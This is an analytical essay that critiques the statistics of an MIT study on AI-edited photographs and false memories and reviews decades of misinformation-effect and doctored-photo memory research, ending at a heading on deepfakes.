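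The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that edited still photographs made people more confident in their false memories, though most accounts of it claim that they did. The researchers write in their discussion that AI-edited images "instilled a misplaced sense of certainty". The MIT Media Lab project page attributes increased confidence to both edited images and videos. In October 2026, Yildirim told Gizmodo's readers that people who viewed the altered images were "overly confident in their false recollections", without distinguishing stills from videos.

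The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in correct answers (P = 0.17) or "unsure" ones (P = 0.87). Ratings of "unsure" answers are hard to interpret, since someone who chooses "unsure" and rates her confidence at 6 may mean she is quite certain she doesn't know. On the 12 unaltered pictures, the groups were about equally sure of their mistakes (P = 0.78).

If the extra confidence is real, it may come from a different kind of mistake. The control group's wrong answers came from forgetting and guessing, and people tend to guess without much confidence. Someone who watched a clip with an added military vehicle did see the vehicle, and her high rating could reflect how clearly she remembers it. The same goes for anyone who thought the questions were about the second set. On this account, the videos raised average confidence by adding mistakes that people make more confidently,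 rather than by making people surer of mistakes they would have made anyway.

### Seven outcomes and one threshold

An overall test for differences between the four groups in their confidence in wrong answers gave P = 0.035. This is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but not at the threshold of about 0.007 that Pataranutaporn and colleagues apply to two other main outcomes, the number of correct answers and a weighted score that combines accuracy with confidence. They do not explain the lower threshold, but it is about 0.05 divided by seven, and their main analysis has seven outcomes: the numbers of wrong, correct and "unsure" answers, the confidence in each, and the weighted score.

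If researchers test seven unrelated outcomes at a threshold of 0.05 and there are no real effects, they have about a 30% chance of at least one significant result. Lowering the threshold to 0.007 reduces that chance to about 5%. The numbers of wrong and correct answers and the weighted score all meet the lower threshold, with P-values of about one in a million or less. The P-value for confidence in wrong answers is 0.035, five times the threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg correction, applied to the seven outcomes, raises it to 0.062, which is still above 0.05.

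The preprint gives the result as "P=0.0354, P>0.05", which is contradictory because 0.0354 is less than 0.05. The researchers may have meant that the value exceeds their stricter threshold, but they call the difference significant in the same sentence. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeat the figure of 1.19 without a caveat and write that confidence was "highest" among people who watched videos of edited pictures. That is true of the averages, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

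The comparisons between pairs of groups have a similar problem. According to the preprint, the researchers corrected these P-values for the number of comparisons, but they appear not to have done so. The overall test and the comparisons use the same average ranks, so the overall test statistic can be calculated from the P-values for pairs of groups. If the three published P-values are uncorrected, they imply a statistic of 8.59, almost matching the 8.58 in the preprint. If they were corrected, one pair of groups would have to differ by more than the overall statistic allows.

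Correcting the three p-values for six comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method raises them to between 0.045 and 0.047, just below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction raises them to 0.08, 0.09 and 0.14. Whether any two groups differ significantly therefore depends on the correction used, which was not the case for the error counts.

The same arithmetic gives a P of about 0.8 for edited stills against control, a result that Pataranutaporn and colleagues leave out. The two groups were practically the same by rank, but their averages were half a step apart. A few very low values in the control group could produce this pattern, because extreme values affect an average much more than they affect ranks.

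### People who made no mistakes

A participant who got none of the 12 critical questions wrong has no wrong answers from which to calculate confidence. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not explain how they handled such people. They could have excluded them or recorded their confidence as zero. Zero would be a poor choice because the scale starts at 1, and because it would lower the average most in the control group, which made the fewest mistakes. That group would then look less confident in its errors partly because more of its members had made none.

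Several signs suggest that the researchers did enter zeros. Judging by the average and spread of the error counts, some five to seven people in the control group probably made no mistakes. The number was probably similar among people who watched videos of unedited pictures, but only about one in each group that saw edits. The two groups with more of these people are also the two whose confidence scores varied unusually widely, with standard deviations of 2.04 and 2.22. If five of the 49 people in the control group had confidence scores of zero, the other 44 would average 5.05 with a standard deviation of 1.4, close to the figures for the groups that saw edits.

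The published tests also fit together best if everyone was included. With all 200 people, the three P-values imply an overall statistic of 8.59, close to the published 8.58. Without the 15 or so people who probably made no mistakes, they would imply about 8.8, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

Much of the same team also counted people without false memories as zeros in a study of simulated witness interviews, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked participants whether they had seen certain details in a video of a robbery. Participants answered from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), and any answer above 4 about a false detail counted as a false memory. The researchers subtracted 4 to get a confidence score, so every false memory scored 1, 2 or 3. The control group's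 average confidence was 0.475, which is possible only if people without false memories counted as 0. The reported doubling of confidence in that study, from 0.475 to 1.02, must therefore partly reflect how many people had any false memories.

The idea that the researchers did the same in the photograph experiment is an inference, which they could confirm or refute by publishing the number of people behind each average. If it is right, removing the zeros may eliminate most of the confidence effect. Removing five zeros would raise the control group's average from 4.54 to 5.05, level with people who saw edited stills, and removing seven would raise it to 5.29. Removing one zero from the group that saw videos of edited pictures would bring its average to 5.52. The gap between these two groups would shrink from 0.88 to between 0.2 and 0.5, and a rough calculation suggests that the uncorrected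 P-value for this comparison would rise from 0.014 to around 0.1.

The check on the unaltered pictures cannot rule this out. All four groups made similar numbers of mistakes on those pictures, so they would have had similar numbers of zeros and shown no false difference. The comparison of confidence in correct answers is less vulnerable to this problem, because nearly everyone got at least one question right. The groups did not differ significantly on that measure.

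### The weighted score

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also combined accuracy and confidence in a single score. They counted a correct answer as +1, an "unsure" answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, then multiplied each value by the confidence rating for that answer and added up the results. A person's score on the 12 critical pictures could range from −84 to 84.

Suppose that a participant answers four questions:

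| Answer | Value | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly remembers the bride smiling | +1 | 6 | +6 |
| Correctly denies seeing a stop sign | +1 | 4 | +4 |
| Wrongly reports a military vehicle | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Is unsure about a uniform | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Her score is 5. If she had been completely certain about the vehicle, with a rating of 7, it would have been 3. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The score also works for people who made no mistakes, since they have nothing to subtract.

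The average score was 32.1 in the control group, 24.8 among people who watched videos of unedited pictures, 15.8 among people who saw edited pictures, and 3.0 among people who watched videos of edited pictures. In the last group, confident wrong answers almost cancelled out the correct ones. The differences between the groups are statistically significant (P = 0.00000001).

This does little to support the finding on confidence, because the score mostly reflects the number of errors. The average was 29 points lower in the group that watched videos of edited pictures than in the control group. If the video group had been no more confident in its errors than the control group, it would still have scored about 7, so higher confidence accounts for about 4 of the 29 points. The standardized difference is about 1.2, almost the same as for the error counts alone.

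There is also a mistake in how the researchers chose their test. They used the Shapiro-Wilk test to check whether the scores followed a bell curve, found P below 0.05 in every group, and concluded that the scores did. This is the wrong way round. The test starts from the assumption that the data follow a bell curve, so a small P-value is evidence against it. Under their own plan, they should then have used the rank-based test. They used an analysis of variance instead, which compares averages and assumes roughly bell-shaped data. (They may also have typed "<" for ">", in which case they chose the right test.)

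An analysis of variance usually tolerates this kind of departure from its assumptions when groups have about 50 people and similar spreads, as these did. The overall result is too strong to depend on the choice of test. The difference in score between videos and stills of edited pictures is less secure (P = 0.03).

The score can also be used to estimate how sure people were of their correct answers, which the preprint shows only in a chart. Among people who watched videos of edited pictures, the 4.64 wrong answers at an average confidence of 5.41 subtract about 25 points. To reach a total of 3.0, the 5.26 correct answers must have added about 28, or 5.35 each. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages and ignores any link between how many mistakes people made and how sure they were of them, but it suggests that these people were about as confident when wrong as when right. In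 the control group, confidence in correct answers works out to between 5.3 and 5.6, which is 0.3 to 0.8 higher than confidence in wrong ones, depending on the number of zeros.

### When confidence is a guide to accuracy

Psychologists have studied the link between confidence and accuracy mostly through police lineups. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed this research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*. They concluded that a witness's confidence can be a very good guide to accuracy, but only when the lineup is fair, the officer running it does not know who the suspect is, and someone records the witness's confidence at the first identification. Under these conditions, a highly confident witness is usually right, and a hesitant one is much more likely to be wrong.

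Confidence measured later is much less useful because it is easy to inflate. Wells and Bradfield (1998), in *"Good, You Identified the Suspect"*, showed people a video of a gunman and then a set of photographs that did not include him, so everyone who picked a photograph was wrong. The experimenters then told some of them that they had identified the suspect. Those people later remembered being more certain when they made their choice, and having a better view of the gunman, than people who were told nothing. In the case of Steve Titus, whom a court wrongly convicted of rape, the victim was hesitant when choosing from photographs but confident by the trial.

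Feedback can also make people surer of things they invented themselves. In *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues showed people a film clip and pressed them to answer questions about events that were not in it. When the interviewer confirmed an invented answer, people were more likely to remember the event later as something they had seen, and were more confident of it. Chan and colleagues' chatbot gave this kind of confirmation, and a week later its users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

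People can be confident in suggested details even when nobody confirms them. In *Creating New Memories That Are Quickly Accessed and Confidently Held*, Loftus, Donders and colleagues (1989) showed people slides of an event and then had them read an account with some misleading details. People who later chose the false details did so about as quickly and confidently as when they relied on real memories. The estimate from the weighted score, that people were about as confident in wrong answers as in correct ones, is what this earlier research on misleading text would lead one to expect. The result can therefore be explained without assuming that AI video has any special effect on confidence.

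Participants in the photograph experiment rated their confidence only after they had seen the second set and been exposed to the false details, so their ratings don't conflict with Wixted and Wells's view of first identifications. The comparison is also loose, since recognizing a face in a lineup is a different task from remembering whether a street had a stop sign.

The researchers would also have needed ratings from before the second set to find out whether the altered pictures inflated anyone's confidence. They could have asked about the military vehicle right after the Pac-Man game and again at the end, then looked at people who had first been unsure or correctly denied seeing it. But the early question might have strengthened people's memory of the original or suggested a vehicle to them. It would be safer to question a separate group before the second set and compare its ratings with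 everyone else's.

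## Why a later picture changes what people report

The photograph experiment follows a procedure that psychologists have used for fifty years to study the misinformation effect. Participants see an event, then receive information that for some of them contains a false detail, and then answer questions about the event. If the misled participants answer less accurately than the others, the false detail has affected what they report.

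This procedure measures people's answers, which a false detail can affect in several ways. It may change their memory of the event, change their answer while leaving that memory intact, or mislead only people who had no such memory. Psychologists have argued about these explanations since the 1970s, and the MIT results fit several of them.

### The broken glass

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, an undergraduate, published one of the earliest of these experiments in 1974. They showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit", "smashed into" or "contacted" each other. The verb affected the estimates, which averaged 40.5 miles per hour for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

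People are poor judges of speed, so the students may simply have taken the verb as a hint. The second experiment is harder to explain that way. Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them the "smashed" question, 50 the "hit" question and 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) recalls the original interpretation that people had combined the film and the question into one memory.

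### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) tested memory with pictures instead of questions. Their 195 students watched 30 slides, each for about three seconds, in which a red Datsun turns right at an intersection and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the intersection and half saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the sign. For about half the students, this question named the wrong sign. After a 20-minute reading task, they saw two almost identical slides side by side, one with each sign, and picked the one they remembered.

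Seventy-five percent of the students whose question named the right sign picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong sign, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Like the MIT control group, the students with the accurate question were exposed to the truth a second time, which may have improved their scores. But a follow-up with three groups of 30 people included a group with a neutral question, which mentioned no sign. After the accurate question, 21 people chose the right slide, compared with 19 after the neutral question and 13 after the misleading one. About three-quarters of the gap between the accurate and misleading questions therefore came from the false detail, and the rest from the accurate reminder. If the same split applied to the photographs, the false details would account for about 1.1 of the 1.5 errors that edited stills seemed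 to add. With only 30 people in each group, the split is very approximate.

The timing of the misleading question also mattered. In an experiment with 648 students, Loftus and colleagues tested them up to a week after they saw the slides. When the misleading question came right after the slides, 46% of the students chose correctly, but when it came just before the test, only 31.5% did. The MIT participants also took their test right after seeing the false version, although their memories of the originals were only minutes old.

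### Four explanations for a wrong answer

Suppose that a student saw a stop sign, read about a yield sign and then picked the slide with the yield sign. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

- **Overwriting:** The yield sign has replaced the stop sign in her memory, and no hint will bring the stop sign back. In a milder version, called blocking, she still has the old memory but the new one keeps her from reaching it.
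- **Source confusion:** She remembers both signs but wrongly believes that the yield sign was in the slides.
- **Gap filling:** She never noticed which sign it was, so she relies on the only one she has heard of.
- **Compliance:** She remembers the stop sign perfectly well, but answers "yield" because she thinks the questionnaire must be right or that the experimenter wants that answer.

The 1978 experiments provide some evidence against compliance. After the test, Loftus and colleagues told the 90 people in the follow-up that a question might have misled them, and asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong slide, only two correctly reported that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This suggests that deliberate compliance was rare, though some people may not have wanted to contradict an answer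 they had just given.

To test for gap filling, the researchers gave another 90 people an outline of the accident scene right after the slides and asked them to fill in what they remembered. In total, 45% drew or named the correct sign. When the outline included a car near the intersection, which drew attention to that spot, the figure rose to 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. At least half the viewers had therefore stored the sign in memory, but many of the others may have had a gap that a misleading question could fill.

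The researchers could not tell whether the original memory is overwritten or survives but can't be retrieved. They pointed out that nobody can prove a lost memory will never come back, because anyone who believes it survives can always say that the experimenter has not yet found the right cue.

### How scores can fall without any change in memory

In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that experiments like these gave no reason to think misleading information affects the original memory. They showed participants slides of a repairman stealing from an office. One slide showed a can of Coke on a desk, but a text that some participants read afterwards described it as 7-Up. In the usual test, participants choose between Coke and 7-Up.

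Suppose that 40 people out of 100 remember the Coke. In the control group, the other 60 guess, and half of them guess right, so 70 people answer correctly, which is close to what real control groups scored. In the misled group, 40 people also remember the Coke. Of the other 60, suppose that 30 remember the 7-Up from the text and choose it, while 30 remember neither and guess, with 15 getting it right. Only 55 people in this group answer correctly, though nobody's memory of the Coke has changed.

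The score falls further if some people remember both drinks but trust the text over what they saw. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) similarly describe a witness named Mike who saw a hammer but reports a screwdriver. On McCloskey and Zaragoza's view, Mike may have missed the hammer and remembered only the later mention of a screwdriver. He may also have remembered both but trusted the later information, or remembered neither and guessed.

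McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore designed a modified test, in which participants choose between the original item and one that is new to them, such as Coke and Sunkist. Someone who remembers only the 7-Up has to guess, just like anyone else who forgot the Coke. The misled group should do worse than the control group only if the text has damaged the memory of the Coke or made it harder to recall. The table continues the example and adds a case in which the text erases half of the original memories.

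| Correct answers out of 100 people | Coke or 7-Up | Coke or Sunkist |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Misled, original memories intact | 40 + 15 = 55 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Misled, half of original memories lost | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 40 = 60 |

In each sum, the first number is the number of people who remember the Coke and the second is the number of lucky guesses. McCloskey and Zaragoza found the usual misinformation effect when 7-Up was one of the choices. When they replaced 7-Up with Sunkist, the misled and control groups did equally well.

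### The replies

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that this view was plausible but doubted that the modified test was sensitive enough to refute it. In the table, the score falls by only 10 points even if the text destroys half of the original memories, because half of the people who lose the memory still guess correctly. An experiment could easily miss a smaller loss.

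Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, found another problem. People who are sure they never saw a Sunkist can choose Coke by elimination, even if they don't remember seeing a Coke. The researchers repeated the experiment with 72 students and asked about each drink or magazine in a separate true-or-false statement.

| Said they had seen | Control group | Misled group |
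|---|---|---|
| The original item | 65% | 43% |
| The item from the text | – | 62% |
| A new item | 24% | 24% |

Misled students were much less likely to recognize the original item, yet they rejected new items as accurately as the control group did. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted the false item (3.6 on a five-point scale) than when they correctly rejected it (3.0). In the misled condition, 19% of the answers accepted both the original item and the false one, so at least some people had kept the original memory alongside the new one. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected that someone who remembered only the 7-Up might assume there had been just one can and therefore reject the Coke. Tversky and Tuchin replied that a cluttered office could easily hold several cans, and that the same reasoning should lead people who remembered only the Coke to reject the 7-Up.

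Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson studied source confusion in a 1989 experiment. Participants saw a picture and then read a text that mentioned objects not in it. Some then took a yes-or-no test on what the picture had contained, and many claimed to have seen objects that were only in the text. Others had to say whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and the text did not mislead them in this way. Participants evidently had some memory of where the details came from but used it only when the question required them to.

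Asking people for everything they remember does not always undo the effect of misinformation. In *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994) told 72 students that the text contradicted some of the slides. They asked the students to write down every version of a detail they remembered, wherever it came from, so the students had no reason to leave out a memory of the original. Students still recalled only 36.8% of the original details that the text had contradicted, compared with 47.2% of the others.

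Guessing could explain part of this gap, because someone who has already written "7-Up" has less reason to guess another drink. To check, the researchers ran the procedure with 36 people who had never seen the critical objects. Lucky guesses would have produced 7.8% correct answers for the control items and 2.8% for the contradicted ones, a difference of about half the gap. When the researchers left out the items that people guessed most often and two that they rarely recalled, the gap remained, at 49.0% against 36.5%. In 11 of 117 cases, students also wrote down a false detail twice, meaning they believed they had both seen and read it. After four experiments of this kind, Belli and colleagues concluded that misleading information can impair memory of the original and also cause source confusion.

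Their review of earlier work helps explain why the modified test had given mixed results. Several experiments had found an effect when the original item was easy to notice and the test came three to seven days later, though others had not. Experiments with inconspicuous items and delays of less than half an hour generally found no effect. Even then, Loftus, Donders and colleagues had found that misled people took longer to choose the right answer, so the false detail was interfering somehow.

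### Recent evidence on the cause

*The misinformation effect* (Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, 2026), which Loftus co-authored, repeated the traffic-sign experiment online. Participants watched a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. In a later session, they read statements by supposed fellow witnesses that named the right sign, the wrong sign or no sign. As in the original experiment, statements naming the wrong sign made people less accurate.

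The researchers then tested for compliance by having participants bet points on their answers according to how confident they were, so that they could lose points by answering to please the experimenter. They also gave participants four possible answers instead of two. The effect shrank but did not disappear, which suggests that compliance explains only part of it.

In a third experiment, participants got the misleading version first and saw the accident afterwards. The false detail should still mislead people if they report it because it is more active in their minds, but not if later details overwrite or block earlier ones, since the true sign now comes last. Wiechert and colleagues found no misinformation effect in this order, which favors overwriting or blocking. They caution that the order itself may have caused this result, and the experiment does not show whether overwriting or blocking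 is responsible.

The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. It found an average standardized difference of 0.735 between misled and control groups. In the photograph experiment, the corresponding difference was 0.83 for edited stills and 1.19 for videos of edited pictures. Neither figure is unusual, because results in the meta-analysis varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The comparison is loose because the measure depends on how many questions a study asks, but it does not suggest that AI-edited photographs distort people's answers more than the misleading sentences used in older studies.

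The meta-analysis also found larger effects in studies whose control groups were more accurate. If gap filling were the only cause, the effects in these studies should be smaller, since people who remember more have fewer gaps. But when a study's participants are attentive, the control group probably scores better and more people probably take in the false detail, so this finding is only weak evidence against gap filling as the sole cause. The meta-analysis concludes that both memory and strategy are involved, and that the misinformation effect may be several related phenomena with different causes.

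### What the MIT test can show about memory

The MIT results can be explained without any change in people's memories of the original pictures. On the critical pictures, 66% of the control group's answers were correct, 19% were wrong and 15% were "unsure". If all the wrong answers were guesses, and people guess right half the time, then another 19% of the answers were lucky guesses and the rest of the correct answers, 47%, came from real memories.

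If a second group remembers just as much, but everyone who would have guessed relies on the edited picture instead, the lucky guesses become errors and the error rate doubles from 19% to 38%. The actual rate among people who watched videos of edited pictures was 38.7%. The group that saw edited stills had a rate of 31.4%, which would require only about two-thirds of the guessers to rely on the picture. Using the edited picture to fill gaps in memory could therefore produce almost the entire effect by itself.

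This calculation does not prove that gap filling was the cause. Some of the control group's errors were probably sincere mistakes about what the pictures showed, which would mean that fewer of them were guesses. But people who saw edits saw each original picture only once, so they probably had more gaps to fill than the control group. Someone who fills a gap may also sincerely believe that the detail was in the original, and so have a false memory without having lost a true one.

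Source confusion is at least as plausible. Most of the older experiments showed the event in pictures and gave the false detail in a text, so people could ask themselves whether they had seen the detail or read it. The MIT participants saw two nearly identical sets of pictures on the same screen, minutes apart. The masked pictures in the questions did not help them tell the two sets apart. The test also resembled the yes-or-no test that misled Lindsay and Johnson's participants, because it did not ask where a detail came from.

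Compliance seems less likely in the MIT experiment than in the older studies. In one of the 1978 experiments, the misleading text supposedly came from someone who had had much longer to study the slides. The MIT participants knew that the second set had been through a filter, so they had little reason to trust it over their own memories. Those who deliberately answered from the edited picture probably misunderstood which set the questions were about.

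Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that people integrate altered content into their existing memories. Their experiment can't test this, because they asked only one question about each picture. Someone who agrees that she saw a military vehicle may also remember the same street without one. Tversky and Tuchin could detect when people remembered both versions, because they asked about the true and false items separately.

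### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A modified test, which leaves the edited version out of the answer choices, would be a good start. For the picture from which the researchers removed a military uniform, participants could choose between the uniform and a raincoat. If people who saw the edit chose the uniform less often than people who saw the original once and no edit, the edit must have damaged the memory or blocked access to it. The test would be harder to design for added objects, where the correct answer is that nothing was there.

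| Explanation | Modified test | "Which set was it in?" | Payment for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Worse than comparison group | Errors remain | Errors remain |
| Source confusion | Same as comparison group | Fewer errors if people can still tell the sets apart | Fewer errors if people try harder |
| Gap filling | Same as comparison group | Fewer errors if people remember seeing the detail in the second set | More "unsure" answers if errors cost money |
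| Compliance | Same as comparison group | Few errors | Few errors |

No single column of this table separates all four explanations, so a good follow-up would combine the tests. It could also include longer delays, because the modified test has mostly detected memory damage after several days. A null result from a test given within minutes, as the MIT test was, would prove little. The researchers could vary the time between the original and the edited picture separately from the time between the edited picture and the test. Loftus and colleagues wanted to do this in 1978 but would have needed nearly three times as many students. Online recruitment makes a larger sample much easier to get.

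The researchers could also reverse the order, as Wiechert and colleagues did, showing the edited pictures first and the originals second, then asking about the originals. People who confuse the two sets should make mistakes in either order, but an edited picture cannot overwrite the memory of an original they haven't seen yet. Because people may remember the more recent set better, another group should see the edited pictures last and answer questions about those, to show how accurate people are about the latest set when no one has tried to mislead them about it.

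## Doctored photographs and deepfakes in other experiments

Psychologists misled people with doctored photographs long before AI could produce them. They have also compared fake pictures and videos with plain text, which the MIT researchers did not do. These older experiments are the best evidence on whether AI adds anything to existing ways of distorting memory.

The MIT experiment tested memory for single details of real pictures, whereas in many other experiments people report a whole event that never happened. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, call a wrong detail in an otherwise true memory a "flawed" memory and keep the term "false memory" for entire events. By that definition, the MIT participants had flawed memories at most, since nobody asked them about an event that had not taken place.

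The percentages also count different things: wrong answers in the MIT experiment, but usually people in experiments on invented events. A higher percentage in one kind of experiment therefore does not mean that its method is more powerful.

### The balloon ride

In 2002, Kimberley Wade and three colleagues published what they believed to be the first experiment on doctored photographs and memory. They collected childhood photographs of 20 students from the students' relatives and used Photoshop to paste each student, with at least one family member, into a picture of a hot air balloon. The relatives confirmed that none of the students had ever been up in a balloon.

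Over one to two weeks, Wade interviewed each student three times about four photographs, three real and one fake. Students who could not remember an event closed their eyes and imagined it, including the weather and the view over the side of the basket. They also took the pictures home and spent a few minutes each night trying to remember.

Nobody remembered the ride when they first saw the picture. By the end of the first interview, 7 of the 20 had reported some memory of it, and by the third interview 10 had. Four of those 10 had clear memories, with details that were not in the photograph. The other six had partial memories, describing feelings or companions without claiming to remember the ride itself. One student at first said he had never thought he'd been in a balloon. By the third interview he was "pretty certain" that it had happened when he was in sixth grade, that it cost about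 $10, and that his mother had stayed on the ground to take the photograph.

With only 20 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Johnson, Magnussen and colleagues, in *Doctored Photographs Create False Memories of Spectacular Childhood Events*, repeated the experiment in Scandinavia and also found that nearly half of the participants claimed to remember the fake event. But an interviewer also helped produce these memories by treating the ride as a fact, coaching the students in imagining it and coming back twice to ask for more. The MIT participants saw each edited picture once and had no interviewer.

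### Pictures against text

Wade's team calculated that earlier experiments with written stories had produced false memories in about 30% of people, so their own rate of 50% suggested that photographs were more persuasive. Maryanne Garry and Wade tested this directly in 2005 by giving some people the fake balloon photograph and others a description of about 45 words, which mentioned a family member and said that the balloon had stayed tied to the ground. The people who read the description were more likely to report false memories.

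Garry and Wade suggested that a text leaves more to the imagination than a photograph, and readers can fill in the scene from their own lives. A photograph fixes the shape of the balloon and the faces in the basket, and any of these details may strike a person as wrong.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the advantage of text. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues gave 53 people both the photograph and the description, several days apart, and varied the order. At the first interview, when each person had seen only one of the two, the descriptions did not produce more false memories than the photographs. The researchers point out that the 2005 text had named the person's hometown, which may have made it more convincing. By the third interview, people who had read the description first reported more false images or memories than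 people who had seen the photograph first (P = 0.04). The two experiments give some reason to think that a doctored photograph works less well than a few sentences, and no reason to think it works better.

An unedited photograph can also strengthen a false story that accompanies it. In *True Photographs and False Memories* (2004), researchers asked 45 students to remember two real events from school and one invented one, and gave 23 of them their old class photographs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Photoshop Your Past*, the invented event was a prank in which the student put green slime in a teacher's desk. Slightly fewer than half of the students who had only the text remembered it, compared with more than 70% of those who also had the photograph. The photograph did not show the prank, but it probably reminded students of the classroom and the teacher, which gave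 them real details to use in imagining the prank.

### Lost in the mall

The best-known experiment on invented events used written accounts instead of pictures. In 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people accounts of four childhood events. Older relatives had supplied three of them, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five and an older woman rescued them. After a written survey and two interviews, six people (25%) reported a full or partial memory of the invented event.

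In *Lost in the mall again* (2023), Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and a pre-registered plan. They excluded another 63 whose relatives thought they might really have got lost as children. The share of people with a false memory rose from 15% in the written survey to 19% in the first interview and 35% in the second. The researchers rated 10 of the 43 people in that last group as having a full memory and 33 a partial one.

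The participants themselves were more cautious. At the end of the second interview, only 14% said they remembered getting lost. Another 52% said they did not remember it but believed it had happened. When the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was fake, 85% correctly identified it.

The British psychologists Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin then reread the transcripts. *Lost in the Mall?*, their reanalysis, broke the invented story into six core details, such as crying and meeting the older woman. None of the 43 people recalled all six. Those with full memories recalled fewer than three on average, and those with partial memories about one. A fifth of those with full memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not explicitly recall being lost. Half of the 43 had described real experiences of getting lost, or something similar, which they could tell apart from the suggested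 event. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin estimate that only five participants, or 4%, could reasonably be said to have a false memory.

Wade and colleagues (2025), in *Still Lost in the Mall*, reject that figure. They argue that people build memories from whatever they have, so they expect a false memory to contain scraps of real experience, general knowledge and speculation. A rule that excludes every account with such scraps will also exclude genuine false memories. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, made the same point when Brewin and Andrews put the share of susceptible people at 15% or less.

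Both sides have a case. A person who remembers a different occasion and says so is a poor example of an implanted memory, but a person who sets an imaginary event in a real shop may be a good one. We can't tell from the coding which description fits most of the 43. Szojka and colleagues note that the people who rated the transcripts often disagreed with each other. Psychologists usually want a score of at least 0.7 or 0.8 on the measure of agreement used, but the replication scored 0.60 and the reanalysis scored as low as 0.49 for some details. The 14% figure comes from the participants' own answers and doesn't depend on coding, so it is probably the safest of the three, though a yes-or-no answer reveals little about how rich a memory is.

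The same criticism applies to the balloon ride. If only clear memories count, the rate falls from 50% to 20%, or four people. Participants are less likely to have confused the balloon ride with a real event, though, because far fewer children ride in balloons than get lost in shops.

The dispute has little bearing on the MIT results. Andrews and Brewin accept that misleading questions can change people's memory of visual details. They doubt only that false memories of complete events are easy to plant.

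### News events that happened differently, or not at all

Most people know public events only through the news, so a doctored news photograph could change what they believe about an event without contradicting anything they experienced themselves. In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed Italian participants either original or doctored pictures of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 march in Rome against the Iraq war. According to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007), 299 people took part, and those who saw the doctored pictures remembered the events as bigger and more violent than they were.

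The doctored picture of Rome had the more detailed effects. People who saw it recalled more physical confrontation, more property damage and more injuries to demonstrators, and they were less inclined to join a protest in future. The picture affected both younger and older adults. As in the MIT experiment, an altered picture changed the details people reported about something real. But someone who remembered almost nothing about the Rome march could have based their answers on the violence in the picture, so the ratings may reflect a new belief more than an altered memory.

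Frenda, Knowles and colleagues (2013), in *False memories of fabricated political events*, tested invented events on a much larger scale. In 2010, 5,269 readers of the online magazine *Slate* answered questions about three real political events and one of five fabricated ones, each with a photograph and a short caption. Half said they remembered the fabricated event, and 27% said they had seen it on the news.

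| Fabricated event | Photograph | Remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton runs an advertisement linking Barack Obama to the pastor Jeremiah Wright | Altered | 68% |
| Dick Cheney rebukes John Edwards in a debate for mentioning his daughter's sexual orientation | Unaltered | 65% |
| Obama shakes hands with the president of Iran | Altered | 47% |
| Senator Joseph Lieberman votes to convict Bill Clinton of perjury | Altered | 40% |
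| George W. Bush entertains a baseball player at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina | Altered | 31% |

The photograph of Cheney and Edwards was genuine and only its caption was false, yet it produced almost the highest rate. Every caption came with a picture, so the experiment can't show how much the pictures contributed, but they evidently didn't need to be altered.

The two events at the top of the table were also close to real ones. Cheney and Edwards did discuss the daughter in their debate, although the moderator had raised the subject and the exchange was polite. The picture of Obama and Wright came from a real Republican advertisement. Many of the readers who "remembered" these events may have had a true memory with a wrong detail. The lower rates for the handshake and the ranch better indicate how often people accept an event with no basis in fact.

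Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember seeing Obama's handshake, and liberals were more likely to remember Bush's time at the ranch. The researchers then revealed that one event was false. Of all participants, 24% had remembered the fabricated event and then failed to identify it as the fake.

### Deepfakes

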